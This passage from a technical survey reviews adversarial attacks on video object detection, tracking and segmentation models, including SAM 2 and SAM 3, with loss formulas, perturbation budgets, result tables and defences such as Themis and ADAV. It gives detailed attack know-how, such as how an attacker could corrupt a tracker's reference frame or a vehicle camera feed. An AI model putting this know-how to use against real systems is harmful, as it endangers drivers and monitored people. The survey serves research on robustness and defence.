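Han and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how Themis works and penalises strong first-layer responses while optimising the patch. At the strongest penalty, Themis identified 82.1% of cases correctly, but the attack's success rate had fallen to 7.9%. This supports their claim that a patch can't easily be effective without causing strong first-layer responses. However, they tested only one kind of informed attack, on still images from ImageNet. The voting rule suggests another weakness. If an image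 contains two patches and either alone can fool the model, no single mask changes the result, so Themis would treat the image as clean.

Searching only key frames also leaves a gap. If the detector processes every frame but Themis searches only one in ten, a pattern that appears just after a search stays unmasked for up to nine frames, or 300 milliseconds, which is longer than the 125-millisecond phantom lasts. Themis would probably miss a phantom anyway, because a phantom doesn't depend on an abnormal cluster of responses.

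As described earlier, ADAV, the defence in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, compares the detector's current output with its output half a second before. If the two differ too much, ADAV finds the pixels that contributed most to the difference and covers them with a neutral colour. To keep the comparison useful while a patch stays in view, it stores only outputs that it has judged clean or already repaired.

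The tests used 100 dashcam videos and a copy of each with a moving patch pasted in. ADAV flagged 95% of patched frames when the patch was at more than 0.8 of its original scale, and 52% when it was smaller. The next table compares ADAV with local gradient smoothing (LGS), which suppresses regions that look like dense noise.

| Defence | mAP, patched | mAP, clean | Frames per second, patched | Frames per second, clean |
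|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.46 | 63 | 63 |
| LGS | 0.30 | 0.38 | 35 | 35 |
| ADAV | 0.36 | 0.44 | 20 | 56 |

ADAV recovers more than half of the lost accuracy and barely reduces performance on clean video. But during an attack it processes only 20 frames per second, too slow to keep up with a camera that records 30. It also raises many false alarms. Its precision for large patches was 0.83, which implies an alarm on about 19% of clean frames if the test contained equal numbers of clean and patched ones. That rate is much higher than the 3% estimated earlier from the average differences between frames.

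The results for small patches matter because a patch on a sign or a car ahead usually looks small when it first comes into view and grows as the camera approaches. If ADAV misses the patch while it is small, it stores the corrupted output as clean and compares later frames with that output. The difference between frames may then never become large enough to trigger a search. The tests did not include an attacker who exploits this or otherwise adapts to the defence.

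The two sets of results are not directly comparable, since the detectors, videos and patches all differ. Themis has the better evidence, because its videos are real camera footage of a printed pattern.

### Altering the scene and altering the camera stream

An attacker who alters the scene doesn't need access to the vehicle. A printed pattern is cheap and can hijack a track in real footage, as ControlLoc showed. But the attacker can't choose the perturbed frames, the light or the angle, and the pattern usually has to transfer to an unknown model. The commercial tests suggest that transfer is currently a serious obstacle, although two of the attacks always worked.

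Han and colleagues don't test attacks that compute a separate perturbation for every frame of a live scene. They consider these attacks impractical because the attacker can't know the scene in advance or compute fast enough. According to the ADAV paper, they are also impractical because changes in lighting and camera noise easily disrupt small perturbations.

A screen gives an attacker more control than a poster because the attacker can choose when an image appears and for how long. The attacker can therefore perturb only a handful of frames out of hundreds. According to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Phantom Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a few altered frames of billboard video were enough to fool Autopilot. The attacker still can't set individual pixel values in the camera's image, or be sure which vehicle's camera is filming the screen.

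Digital attacks with a budget of 8/255 and an exact set of perturbed frames require access to the video stream between the camera and the model. In a vehicle, this means controlling the camera, the connection or the computer. An attacker who controls the computer could often replace the frames, change the list of detected objects or send false driving commands, all of which are simpler than computing a perturbation. A small perturbation is mainly useful if the attacker controls only the camera or its connection, or if people or other software check the footage and would notice a cruder change. The limited time to process each frame is less of an obstacle than access, since a universal perturbation can be computed in advance.

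Precise attacks on chosen frames are most realistic on stored video, because someone who submits a recording to an analysis service controls every pixel and has no time limit. The service may resize or compress the file before running the model, which can weaken the perturbation, as resizing did in the tests of TOG and DAG. An attacker who knows about this step can include it among the transformations in EOT.

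## 2020 to 2023: perturbing only the first frame

An attacker with access to a stored video may need to change only one frame. A model that follows a single marked object compares every later frame with features from the first frame, where the object is marked. A perturbation that corrupts those features can cause errors on every later frame, even though the later frames are clean.

Models with a fixed list of classes are less vulnerable to attacks on the first frame. A semantic segmentation model learns during training what pedestrians look like, so a clean later frame contains everything it needs to label one. A video object segmentation model can extract equally good features from that frame, but those features don't indicate which pedestrian the user marked in the first frame.

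### The template in a Siamese tracker

A single-object tracker receives a box around an object on the first frame and returns a box for the same object on each later frame. Siamese trackers do this by running the same network on two images. One is the template, the patch of the first frame inside the marked box. The other is the search region, the part of the current frame around the object's last predicted position. On each frame, the tracker does the following:

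1. Cut out the search region and extract its features.
2. Compare them with the template's features, which gives a confidence score for each candidate box.
3. Lower the scores of candidates far from the last predicted position, since objects seldom move far between frames.
4. Return the candidate with the highest score.

The template and the network's weights stay fixed throughout the video, so a change to the first frame affects late frames as directly as early ones, whereas in a recurrent model its effect can fade.

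A wrong prediction also makes the next one more likely to be wrong. Once the tracker has drifted, step 3 lowers the true object's score, or the object lies outside the search region.

### Corrupting the template

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *One-shot Adversarial Attacks on Visual Tracking with Dual Attention*, describe what they believe was the first attack to perturb only the target patch in the first frame. *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations* (2020) uses "one-shot" differently, for a perturbation that the attacker computes once from the template and then adds to every later search region.

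Chen and colleagues simulate tracking on the first frame itself, using a search region twice the size of the object. Let $z$ be the clean template, $z^*$ the perturbed one, and $f(z^*, x_i)$ the confidence for candidate $x_i$. The attack ranks the candidates by their confidence and minimises

$$L = \alpha\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{45} w_i f(z^*, x_i) - \sum_{i=90}^{135} f(z^*, x_i)\Big] - \sum_{j} \big\| w'_j\big(\phi_j(z^*) - \phi_j(z)\big)\big\|_2,$$

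where $\phi_j$ is channel $j$ of the features and $\alpha$ is between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the tracker.

The part in square brackets lowers the scores of the 45 best candidates and raises the scores of those ranked 90th to 135th. Promoting the second-best candidate would achieve little, because many candidates lead to almost the same box, and promoting the most distant one wouldn't work well because the tracker lowers the scores of distant candidates. The weights $w_i$ range from 0.5 to 2 and are highest for candidates close to the best one.

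The last part pushes the template's features away from their clean values. Its weights $w'_j$ give the most active channels up to twice the influence of the least active.

The perturbation budget is 16/255, twice what many digital attacks use, but the attack changes only the marked object. The optimisation stops after 100 updates, or earlier if a candidate that originally ranked below 45th becomes the top one.

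Chen and colleagues tested five trackers on three benchmarks. For OTB100 and LaSOT, the table gives precision, the percentage of frames in which the centre of the predicted box is within 20 pixels of the true centre. For GOT-10k, it gives the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes, also as a percentage. The two versions of SiamRPN++ have different backbones.

| Tracker | OTB100, clean | OTB100, random noise | OTB100, attack | LaSOT, clean | LaSOT, attack | GOT-10k, clean | GOT-10k, attack |
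|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | 76.5 | 73.4 | 27.1 | 34.4 | 12.0 | 53.8 | 34.6 |
| SiamRPN | 87.6 | 83.1 | 27.8 | 42.4 | 10.8 | 60.8 | 31.2 |
| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 91.4 | 85.0 | 33.7 | 50.2 | 12.2 | 65.1 | 31.2 |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet-v2) | 86.4 | 80.7 | 35.3 | 45.5 | 11.4 | 64.1 | 39.4 |
| SiamMask | 83.7 | 83.6 | 65.0 | 46.3 | 34.3 | 64.4 | 55.6 |

On OTB100, the attack lowered the first four trackers' scores by 49 to 60 points, while random noise on the same patch lowered them by 3 to 6. SiamMask, which also outlines the object, lost only 19 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning to segment the object gives it more robust features. But their loss function doesn't include SiamMask's mask output, so an attack designed for that tracker might lower its score further.

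Corrupting the features alone was almost as effective as using the whole loss. On SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, the loss's feature term by itself reduced precision on OTB100 to 34.3, compared with 33.7 for the whole loss. That term doesn't use the search region or any candidate box, so the result is good evidence that the damage comes from the corrupted reference and that the attacker doesn't need to anticipate the later frames.

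It is less clear how often the trackers found the object again. On GOT-10k, the first four trackers still returned a box with an overlap above 50% on 26.5 to 34.7% of frames. The average doesn't show how many of these frames came before the tracker drifted, after it recovered, or from videos on which the attack failed. Two trackers also have identical scores under attack on this benchmark, which may be a copying error.

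All these attacks were white-box, and Chen and colleagues did not test transfer. *Only Once Attack* (2023), which also perturbs only the template, calls the effects of earlier first-frame attacks insufficient. It argues that perturbing every frame takes more computation and increases the risk of discovery.

### Reading from a memory bank

In video object segmentation, the reference is a set of features in a memory bank. Space-time memory networks introduced this design in 2019, and *HODOR* (2022) reports that nearly all later methods also match pixels across frames. XMem (2022) adds a long-term store for longer videos.

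Shen and colleagues write the memory-reading step as

$$A_i = \mathrm{softmax}(F_i B^\top)\,B + F_i,$$

where $F_i$ contains the features of frame $i$ and $B$ the stored features of earlier frames. The product $F_i B^\top$ measures how similar each location in the current frame is to each stored location. The softmax function turns these similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, so a location takes most of its information from the entries it resembles most. The model then adds the current frame's own features and predicts the mask from the result.

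Space-time memory networks keep the numbers used for matching separate from the content they retrieve, which makes the effect of an attack easier to follow. Suppose one location on a pedestrian in frame 14 is compared with three stored locations from frame 1. Its similarity is 3 to the pedestrian, 1 to the road and 0 to a building. Softmax raises $e$ to each of these numbers and divides by the total, so the pedestrian entry gets a weight of

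$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^1 + e^0} = \frac{20.1}{23.8} = 0.84.$$

The attacker perturbs frame 1 to swap the similarities for pedestrian and road. The pedestrian entry now gets a weight of 0.11, and the road entry gets 0.84. Frame 14 is clean, but most of what the model retrieves for this location is background.

The bank also receives entries built from the masks predicted on later frames. The table adds one such entry, with a similarity of 3, from frame 2, which is clean and shows the pedestrian.

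| Pedestrian entry from frame 1 | Pedestrian entry from frame 2 | Total weight on entries stored as the object |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Stored as object | 0.92 |
| Clean | Stored as background | 0.46 |
| Corrupted | Stored as object | 0.52 |
| Corrupted | Stored as background | 0.06 |

If the model misses the pedestrian on frame 2, it stores the pedestrian's appearance as background. Because frame 2 is clean, this wrong entry closely matches later frames and strengthens the error. If the model outlines the pedestrian correctly on frame 2, the new entry raises the weight from 0.11 to 0.52, and the model may recover. The second row shows why a mistake on a later frame is less serious while the first entry is intact.

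These numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict any model's behaviour, because real banks hold many more entries and a network turns the retrieved features into a mask. Chen and colleagues left out trackers that update themselves because they considered such trackers easier to attack. The numbers give reason to doubt this, since an update can reinforce an error but can also add correct information from a clean frame.

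The attack's effect also depends on the form of the user's input. If the user supplies a complete mask, the attacker can corrupt the image features stored with it but not the mask itself. If the user gives only a click or a box, the model has to predict the first mask, so the perturbation can make that mask wrong as well.

### Two attacks on video object segmentation

Attacks on these models appeared in 2023, three years after the attack on Siamese trackers. A year earlier, *Towards Robust Video Object Segmentation with Adaptive Object Calibration* (2022) had reported a clear drop in accuracy for two leading models, AOT and STCN, under simple random noise. The models most accurate on clean video weren't consistently the most robust.

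Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Video Object Segmentation via One-shot Adversarial Attacks*, perturb the first frame and address three weaknesses of a simple pixel-by-pixel loss:

- If the user marks several objects, the attack may succeed on some and fail on others. With a loss averaged over pixels, a car covering 60,000 pixels would count 20 times as much as a cyclist covering 3,000.
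- Most of the frame is background, so the attack can spend its effort there.
- The object's boundary may survive the attack.

Their white-box attack addresses these problems with two mechanisms, Objective Attention and Boundary Attention, which direct it towards the objects at both the pixel and object levels. The pedestrian weights in the 2017 attacks on single images had the same purpose.

For black-box attacks, Jiang and colleagues add a module, Video Diverse Input, that uses data augmentation (altered copies of the input) to simulate the history a model would have accumulated from earlier frames. Without this step, a perturbation optimised on one frame could easily depend on one model's response to that exact frame. They report that existing models were more vulnerable to their attacks than to other leading attacks in both white-box and black-box settings. They also compare how different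 memory and matching designs affect robustness.

*Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation with Hard Region Discovery* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the segmentation model's gradients to choose where to concentrate the attack. The gradients are used to find regions where the model has difficulty separating the object from the background, and the resulting hardness map guides the perturbation of the first frame. A small change is more likely to alter the prediction in these regions because the model is already close to making a mistake there. The attack doesn't require the object's class, which suits a task where users can mark any object. Li and colleagues report that it significantly reduced the accuracy of several leading models on three benchmarks.

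The two methods probably favour some of the same pixels, since a model is often least certain along an object's edge. The main difference is that a hardness map can also highlight confusing areas elsewhere, such as a second pedestrian in similar clothes.

In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) tested both attacks on SAM 2, a later model, with a budget of 4/255 on the first frame. The attack by Jiang and colleagues reduced J&F from 91.9 to 19.4 on DAVIS and from 86.7 to 16.6 on YouTube-VOS, a second video benchmark. The attack by Li and colleagues reduced it to 32.1 on DAVIS and 22.8 on YouTube-VOS. These scores are averages over the whole video, so even if the model scored zero on all other DAVIS frames, it could have returned to its normal score of about 92 on at most 21% of frames under the stronger attack and 35% under the weaker one.

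Shen and colleagues explain how a model may recover after an attack has emptied the first mask. They argue that earlier attacks, including both of these, concentrate on the predicted mask, whereas predictions for later frames depend on the stored features. The model calculates a value for each pixel and applies a cut-off to produce the mask, but it writes to memory using the values from before the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, and the attack lowers the pedestrian's pixels to 0.4 while the background is at 0.02. The mask is empty, but the pedestrian still stands out in the stored features, so the model may find the pedestrian again on a later, clean frame.

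### What the attacker has to know, and when

A white-box attacker needs the model's weights, the first frame and the position of the object marked in it, but not the rest of the video. Chen and colleagues optimise the perturbation using only the first frame, so *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (2024) describes their attack as taking place before tracking begins.

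The frame must already be perturbed when the model extracts the reference features from it. An attacker can easily arrange this in a stored file if the user always marks the object on frame 1. If the user marks it on frame 40 instead and the model only works forwards from there, a perturbation on frame 1 has no effect. Marking the object again on a clean frame would also give the model a correct reference.

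Live video is harder to attack in this way. An operator who clicks on a person in a surveillance feed chooses both the object and the moment, and the attacker learns of the choice only after the camera has captured the frame. The attacker could add a universal perturbation to every frame until the operator clicks, but at 30 frames per second, a ten-second wait would mean perturbing 300 frames to corrupt one reference frame. The attacker also couldn't tailor the perturbation to a particular object and frame.

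As with an attack on a key frame, the attacker has little control over which later frames change, because the model uses the same features for all of them. The tracker attack and the two segmentation attacks do not try to limit the error to one chosen frame.

Checks that compare successive outputs are likely to miss these errors because the errors last. AdvIT also has no earlier frame to check the first one against. A system could wait for frame 2, warp it back onto frame 1 and compare the features before storing a reference. At 30 frames per second, that would delay the start of tracking by at least 33 milliseconds.

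## From 2024: attacks on SAM 2 and SAM 3

Like the models that researchers attacked in 2023 by perturbing the first frame, SAM 2 (2024) and SAM 3 (2025) keep features of the marked object in a memory bank. But SAM 2 and SAM 3 accept more kinds of prompt, and attacks designed for their predecessor, SAM, did much less damage to SAM 2. Researchers then designed new attacks and reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether perturbing a single frame is enough.

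### Prompts and streaming memory

SAM (Segment Anything Model) outlines an object in a still image after a user clicks on it or draws a box around it. SAM 2 extends this to video. The user gives a point, a box or a mask, usually on the first frame, and the model outlines the same object on the frames that follow. It processes the frames one by one as they arrive, in the two stages described earlier. It first stores a permanent entry for the prompted frame, then matches each new frame against the memory bank. An image encoder extracts each frame's features, and a decoder produces several candidate masks, estimates how well each one fits the object, and keeps the best. A memory encoder then combines this mask with the frame's features to make a new entry. As new entries arrive, older ones drop out, except for the permanent entry.

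With SAM 3, the user can also type a short phrase such as "white car". A detector finds every object that matches the phrase, and a tracker with the same memory design as SAM 2 follows each one. The detector and the tracker share an image encoder, so one perturbation can disturb both.

The detector first estimates whether the image contains anything that matches the phrase. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, give the final score of candidate $i$ as

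$$s_i = \sigma(\ell_i)\,\sigma(p),$$

where $\sigma(\ell_i)$ is the probability that the candidate is correct and $\sigma(p)$ is the probability that the phrase applies to the image at all. Suppose the detector finds three white cars with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the shared probability is 0.95. The scores are 0.86, 0.76 and 0.67, and all three cars pass a threshold of 0.5. If an attack lowers the shared probability to 0.5, the scores fall to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and all three cars disappear at once.

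### UAP-SAM2: one perturbation for every frame

In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tested attacks designed for SAM on SAM 2. The difference was clearest for DarkSAM, a universal perturbation that makes SAM segment nothing. With a budget of 10/255, it cut SAM's average score on two video collections by 98%, but SAM 2's by only 22%.

They ran two experiments to find out why. In the first, they computed a DarkSAM perturbation on the first frame and added it to that frame and all later ones. SAM 2 still segmented the object well, even when they raised the perturbation budget to 32/255. In the second, they perturbed one randomly chosen frame in the middle of a video, and SAM 2 segmented that frame almost normally. Its output became noticeably worse only when they also disturbed the features of earlier frames. They concluded that attacking a single frame is ineffective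 because the memory bank guides the model back to the object. The evidence from the second experiment consists of example images.

Their own attack, UAP-SAM2, therefore adds one universal perturbation to every frame. To keep it from depending on one particular prompt, they divide each training frame into 256 regions and place a random prompt in each. The attack minimises the sum of three losses:

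- The semantic confusion loss pushes the object's pixels towards the background label, especially where the model is undecided.
- The feature shift loss moves the encoder's features for a perturbed frame away from those for the clean frame and towards those for frames from other videos.
- The memory misalignment loss makes the features of successive perturbed frames differ, so that the current frame no longer matches the stored ones.

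With $E$ as the image encoder and $\tilde x_i$ as perturbed frame $i$, the memory misalignment loss is

$$L_{\text{memory}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \cos\big(E(\tilde x_{i+1}),\, E(\tilde x_i)\big).$$

The paper prints this loss and the feature shift loss with the opposite sign, so minimising them as printed would make the features more alike. Since every frame receives the same perturbation, the attack can't push the features of neighbouring frames apart by alternating between two patterns. Presumably the perturbation makes the encoder respond much more strongly to the small differences between those frames.

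The table gives the mIoU for the smallest version of SAM 2, with a point prompt and a budget of 10/255. UAPGD is a universal version of PGD, and UAD attacks the encoder's features without a prompt. MOSE is a collection of crowded scenes in which objects often disappear and return. Zhou and colleagues used 100 videos from each collection, with 15 frames per video.

| Attack | YouTube-VOS | DAVIS | MOSE |
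|---|---|---|---|
| DarkSAM | 67.5 | 57.0 | 52.0 |
| UAD | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.5 |
| UAPGD | 42.6 | 53.6 | 50.8 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 37.0 | 42.5 | 33.7 |

SAM 2 averaged more than 76 on clean video and images. UAP-SAM2 was the strongest attack on all three collections, but the model kept roughly half of its normal score. Perturbations trained with box prompts did slightly less damage, leaving scores of 45 to 49. The clips were only 15 frames long, or half a second at 30 frames per second, which leaves little time for errors to build up or fade.

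### DistractAttack: similar objects nearby

UAP-SAM2 is designed mainly to erase the object. Gebremedhin and colleagues instead use distractors, other regions that the model could mistake for the object. Some of these distractors appear in the candidate masks that SAM 2 discards. In ten clean videos, these masks differed more from each other when the model was less confident, and its attention moved away from the object.

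Their attack, DistractAttack, runs the model on the clean and perturbed versions of a video in parallel and collects distractors from three sources:

- places in the clean frame whose features resemble the object more than its background;
- regions that appear in a discarded candidate mask but not in the selected one;
- regions outside the object that attract the decoder's attention in the perturbed version.

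The attack stores the appearance of up to ten distractors and updates this record as the video continues. Three equally weighted losses then guide the perturbation. The mask loss lowers the model's confidence on the pixels where the clean run found the object. Unlike the losses in many earlier attacks, it doesn't suppress the rest of the frame, so the mask can reappear elsewhere.

The displacement loss raises the model's confidence in the distractor regions. Raising it equally everywhere works poorly because SAM 2 is designed to follow one object, so the loss gives more weight to regions that resemble the stored distractors. For example, SAM 2 might be following one cyclist while two others have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 to the closest stored distractor. Dividing these similarities by the paper's temperature of 0.1 and applying softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the loss mainly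 raises confidence in the cyclist with the higher similarity.

The clutter loss changes the features. For a feature $q$ from the perturbed frame, it is

$$L_q = -\log \frac{\sum_{e} \exp(\cos(q,e)/\tau)}{\sum_{e} \exp(\cos(q,e)/\tau) + \sum_{p} \exp(\cos(q,p)/\tau)},$$

where $e$ runs over the stored distractors, $p$ over clean views of the object, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar features from dissimilar ones. The loss falls as $q$ becomes more like the distractors and less like the object.

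Gebremedhin and colleagues tested two forms of the attack on SAM2.1-L, the largest version of an updated SAM 2. One form computes a single perturbation for each video and adds it to every frame. The other perturbs only the prompted first frame. The researchers adapted earlier attacks to both settings where possible. The table gives the average J&F over 100 videos from four collections, with a mask prompt.

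| Attack | Every frame, 8/255 | First frame only, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| DarkSAM | 72.8 | 57.6 |
| SegPGD | 68.2 | 46.6 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 58.7 | 33.4 |
| Hard-region attack by Li and colleagues | not tested | 29.6 |
| First-frame attack by Jiang and colleagues | not tested | 24.5 |
| DistractAttack | 51.0 | 19.6 |

All seven older attacks tested in both settings did more damage when they perturbed only the first frame than when they perturbed every frame, even though the first-frame budget was half as large. The gap is wider when the budgets match. At 4/255, DistractAttack left a J&F of 62.0 when it perturbed every frame and 19.6 when it perturbed only the first. At 16/255, the scores were 49.9 and 17.8.

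The attack works almost as well without the later frames. It perturbed only one frame to reach the score of 19.6, but it collected distractors from 20 frames. When it collected them from the first frame alone, the score was 22.0.

Despite the attack's name, the model seldom switched to another object. In a separate test on 104 tracking videos, the first-frame attack produced an empty mask on 66% of the frames where the object was visible, and a mask in entirely the wrong place on 9%. When every frame was perturbed, 16% of the masks were empty and 11% were in the wrong place. Removing the displacement loss weakened the first-frame attack, raising J&F from 19.6 to 37.6, and using the mask loss alone raised it to 47.8. Pulling the features towards a specific distractor therefore seems to remove the object more thoroughly than only suppressing its mask, even when the model doesn't follow the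 distractor.

### AUV: corrupting what the model stores

DistractAttack must compute a new perturbation for each video. AUV, by Shen and colleagues, is universal, but unlike UAP-SAM2 it uses different losses for the prompted frame and the frames after it. This design follows from their argument, described earlier, that an emptied mask can leave traces of the object in memory.

For the prompted frame, let $E_1$ be the memory entry from the clean video and $\tilde E_1$ the entry from the perturbed one. Let $E_1^{\varnothing}$ be the entry that the memory encoder would produce for the clean frame with an empty mask. With $n$ as the number of values in an entry, the loss is

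$$L_{\text{init}} = \frac{\|\tilde E_1 - E_1^{\varnothing}\|_2^2}{n} + \exp\!\left(-\frac{10\,\|\tilde E_1 - E_1\|_2^2}{n}\right).$$

The first term pulls the entry towards one that contains no object, and the exponential pushes it away from the clean entry. The exponential equals 1 when the mean squared difference from the clean entry is zero, 0.37 when the difference is 0.1, and 0.007 when it is 0.5, so the push almost stops once the entry has moved far enough.

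On later frames, AUV attacks the features that result from reading the memory. They normally have a peak at the object's position, which the decoder uses to draw the mask. AUV minimises their variance across the frame:

$$L_{\text{prop}}^{(i)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u} \big\|\tilde A_i(u) - \tilde\mu_i\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\tilde A_i(u)$ contains the features at position $u$ of frame $i$, $\tilde\mu_i$ is their average over all positions, and $n$ is now the number of values in $\tilde A_i$. Suppose one feature is 1 at the pedestrian's position and 0 at nine others. Its mean is 0.1 and its variance is 0.09. If the attack changes all ten values to 0.1, the mean stays the same but the variance falls to zero, and the decoder can no longer tell where the pedestrian is.

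Training starts with the loss for the prompted frame and adds the other loss later. Flattening the later features is much harder if the first memory entry still describes the object clearly.

Shen and colleagues retrained UAP-SAM2 on SAM 3 under the same conditions, with a budget of 10/255. The scores are J&F, except on YouTube-VOS, where the score is a similar average over object classes.

| Videos and prompt | Clean | UAP-SAM2 | AUV |
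|---|---|---|---|
| DAVIS17, mask | 92.2 | 55.4 | 8.4 |
| DAVIS17, point | 72.1 | 23.9 | 7.1 |
| DAVIS17, box | 89.1 | 47.4 | 7.6 |
| YouTube-VOS 2019, mask | 89.7 | 46.3 | 14.0 |
| MOSEv1, mask | 78.4 | 36.4 | 21.1 |
| MOSEv2, mask | 60.3 | 30.4 | 24.6 |

A mask prompt protects SAM 3 considerably against UAP-SAM2 but hardly at all against AUV, probably because the memory entries are almost the same for every kind of prompt. Entries from different kinds of prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, compared with 0.61 to 0.86 for the features the decoder uses to draw the mask. A perturbation trained only with point prompts still reduced the DAVIS17 score with mask prompts to 17.7.

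The method also worked on several other models, with a separate perturbation trained for each. On DAVIS17, scores fell from 86.2 to 24.0 for XMem, from 87.9 to 18.3 for Cutie, and from 89.0 to 12.1 for the "base plus" version of SAM 2.1.

The attack's effect depends heavily on the perturbation budget. With mask prompts on DAVIS17, SAM 3 scored 55.6 at 4/255 and 18.1 at 6/255. On MOSEv2, the smallest budget did the most damage, with scores of 21.0 at 4/255 and 24.6 at 10/255. Any perturbation that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, so the optimisation can't have found the best attack at 10/255.

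AUV also takes effect early. On DAVIS17 with mask prompts, the score first collapsed 5.5% of the way into the video (latency), compared with 52.5% for UAP-SAM2. It collapsed on 89.2% of frames (coverage), compared with 35.9% for UAP-SAM2.

Shen and colleagues varied which frames they used in training and which they perturbed in the test to separate the effect of the prompted frame from that of later frames. The table gives J&F on DAVIS17 with mask prompts.

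| Frames used in training | First frame perturbed | Later frames perturbed | All frames perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 47.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Later only | 70.1 | 13.6 | 28.9 |
| Both | 23.3 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

Training on later frames makes the first-frame attack stronger, reducing the score from 47.2 to 23.3, even though the test leaves those later frames clean. Surprisingly, in the first two rows, perturbing the first frame as well as the later ones helped the model. For the perturbation trained only on later frames, the score rose from 13.6 to 28.9, and the same happened on YouTube-VOS and MOSEv1. This may be because the stored entry and the current frame both then contain the same pattern, so they match better than a clean entry and a perturbed frame would. Training on both stages mostly removes this effect.

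In the mid-video tests, the attacker leaves the first 19 frames clean and perturbs every frame from frame 20 onwards. The score collapsed on 88.1% of the remaining DAVIS17 frames that the unattacked model had segmented successfully, and on 84.6% for YouTube-VOS. The figures for UAP-SAM2 were 43.6% and 47.4%. By frame 20 the bank contains clean entries for the prompted frame and recent frames, but these give little protection when every new frame is perturbed. An attacker on a live stream can therefore start after the operator marks the object. The results don't show how soon after frame 20 the output fails, because the latency figures cover only attacks that begin on the first frame.

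### Attacks when the prompt is a phrase

A phrase such as "white car" applies equally to every frame, so the model depends less on the prompted frame than it does after a click on a particular car.

To test how far an attack spreads in this case, Wang and colleagues trained a universal perturbation on 100 still images with a budget of 8/255. Their attack, Universal Concept Disruption, lowers the final detection scores, shrinks or displaces the masks, and moves the image features away from their clean values. On still images, it cut SAM 3's average precision for masks from 59.4 to 18.7. Suppressing only the probability that the phrase applies, which is a shared factor in the score formula, cut it only to 57.3, so that factor is not an easy target by itself.

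They then added the perturbation to the beginning of 15-frame clips and scored only the clean frames that followed. The test used 50 videos.

| Perturbed frames | Scored frames | Precision, clean video | Precision, attacked video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–15 | 47.5 | 43.5 |
| 1–7 | 8–15 | 48.3 | 43.0 |
| 1–14 | 15 | 53.9 | 43.6 |

This design gives unusually clear evidence that errors spread, because every scored frame is clean. But the spread is small. Even after 14 perturbed frames, the model kept about four-fifths of its normal score on the clean last frame. The detector can probably find the object again by searching that frame for the phrase. The spread may also be small because the perturbation was trained only on still images, so nothing in the loss encouraged it to damage the memory. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

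Perturbing every frame works much better. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with AdvPCS, a later attack by the UAP-SAM2 team that targets SAM 3's detector. AdvPCS trains the perturbation on the prompts that are hardest to attack, such as the synonym for which the detector is most confident. One loss pushes the detector's scores down to a probability of about 1%, and another makes the changes in memory from one frame to the next differ from those in the clean video.

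With perturbations limited to 10/255, AdvPCS reduced SAM 3's video mIoU from 68.5 to 0.0 with text prompts, but only from 88.1 to 41.1 with box prompts on DAVIS. AUV did not weaken in this way with box prompts. This suggests that attacking the shared memory is more effective than attacking the detector when the user marks the object directly, but the two papers used different training videos and metrics.

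### Is one perturbed frame enough?

Zhou and colleagues concluded that attacking a single frame is ineffective. This seems to contradict the later results for DistractAttack and AUV, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| Experiment | Perturbed frames | Perturbation | Budget | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkSAM, in the UAP-SAM2 paper | all | computed on the first frame | 10/255 to 32/255 | point | little damage |
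| Middle frame, in the UAP-SAM2 paper | one, chosen at random | added to that frame | not given | point | little damage in example images |
| DistractAttack | prompted frame | fitted to each video | 4/255 | mask | J&F from 87.2 to 19.6 |
| AUV | prompted frame | universal | 10/255 | mask | J&F from 92.2 to 23.3 |
| Universal Concept Disruption | prompted frame | universal, trained on images | 8/255 | phrase | precision from 47.5 to 43.5 |

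Much of the contradiction is only apparent, because neither UAP-SAM2 experiment perturbed the prompted frame alone. The DarkSAM experiment tested whether a perturbation computed on one frame still works on others. The middle-frame experiment left intact the entry for the prompted frame, which is the one that stays in memory.

The losses explain part of the difference. In tests by Gebremedhin and colleagues that perturbed only the prompted frame, DarkSAM's losses left a J&F of 57.6, while UAP-SAM2's left 33.4. UAP-SAM2's losses therefore work well in a setting that the paper's conclusion appears to rule out. The kind of prompt probably matters too, as the weak result with phrases suggests, although that attack also used a different loss. The budget can't explain the difference, since DistractAttack succeeded with the smallest one. The perturbation also doesn't have to fit a particular video,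 because AUV's is universal.

Results differ on which frames matter most. With DistractAttack, perturbing the first frame did far more damage than perturbing all of them. With AUV, perturbing only the later frames left a J&F of 9.6, compared with 23.3 for the first frame only. These two scores measure different things, because later errors in a first-frame attack must come through the memory, while perturbed pixels in the later frames can cause errors there directly. The score of 9.6 is therefore not evidence that the attack's effect spread between frames.

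The amount of optimisation also differs. DistractAttack makes ten passes over a video to find a perturbation that must work on up to 100 frames, which is harder than fitting one frame in the same number of passes. AUV trains its perturbation on a large collection of videos for ten epochs. Five extra passes made DistractAttack's shared perturbation only slightly stronger, reducing J&F from 51.0 to 49.8, so too little optimisation is probably not the whole explanation. The matching effect in AUV's results may also contribute, since DistractAttack's shared perturbation puts the same pattern in the memory and in the current frame.

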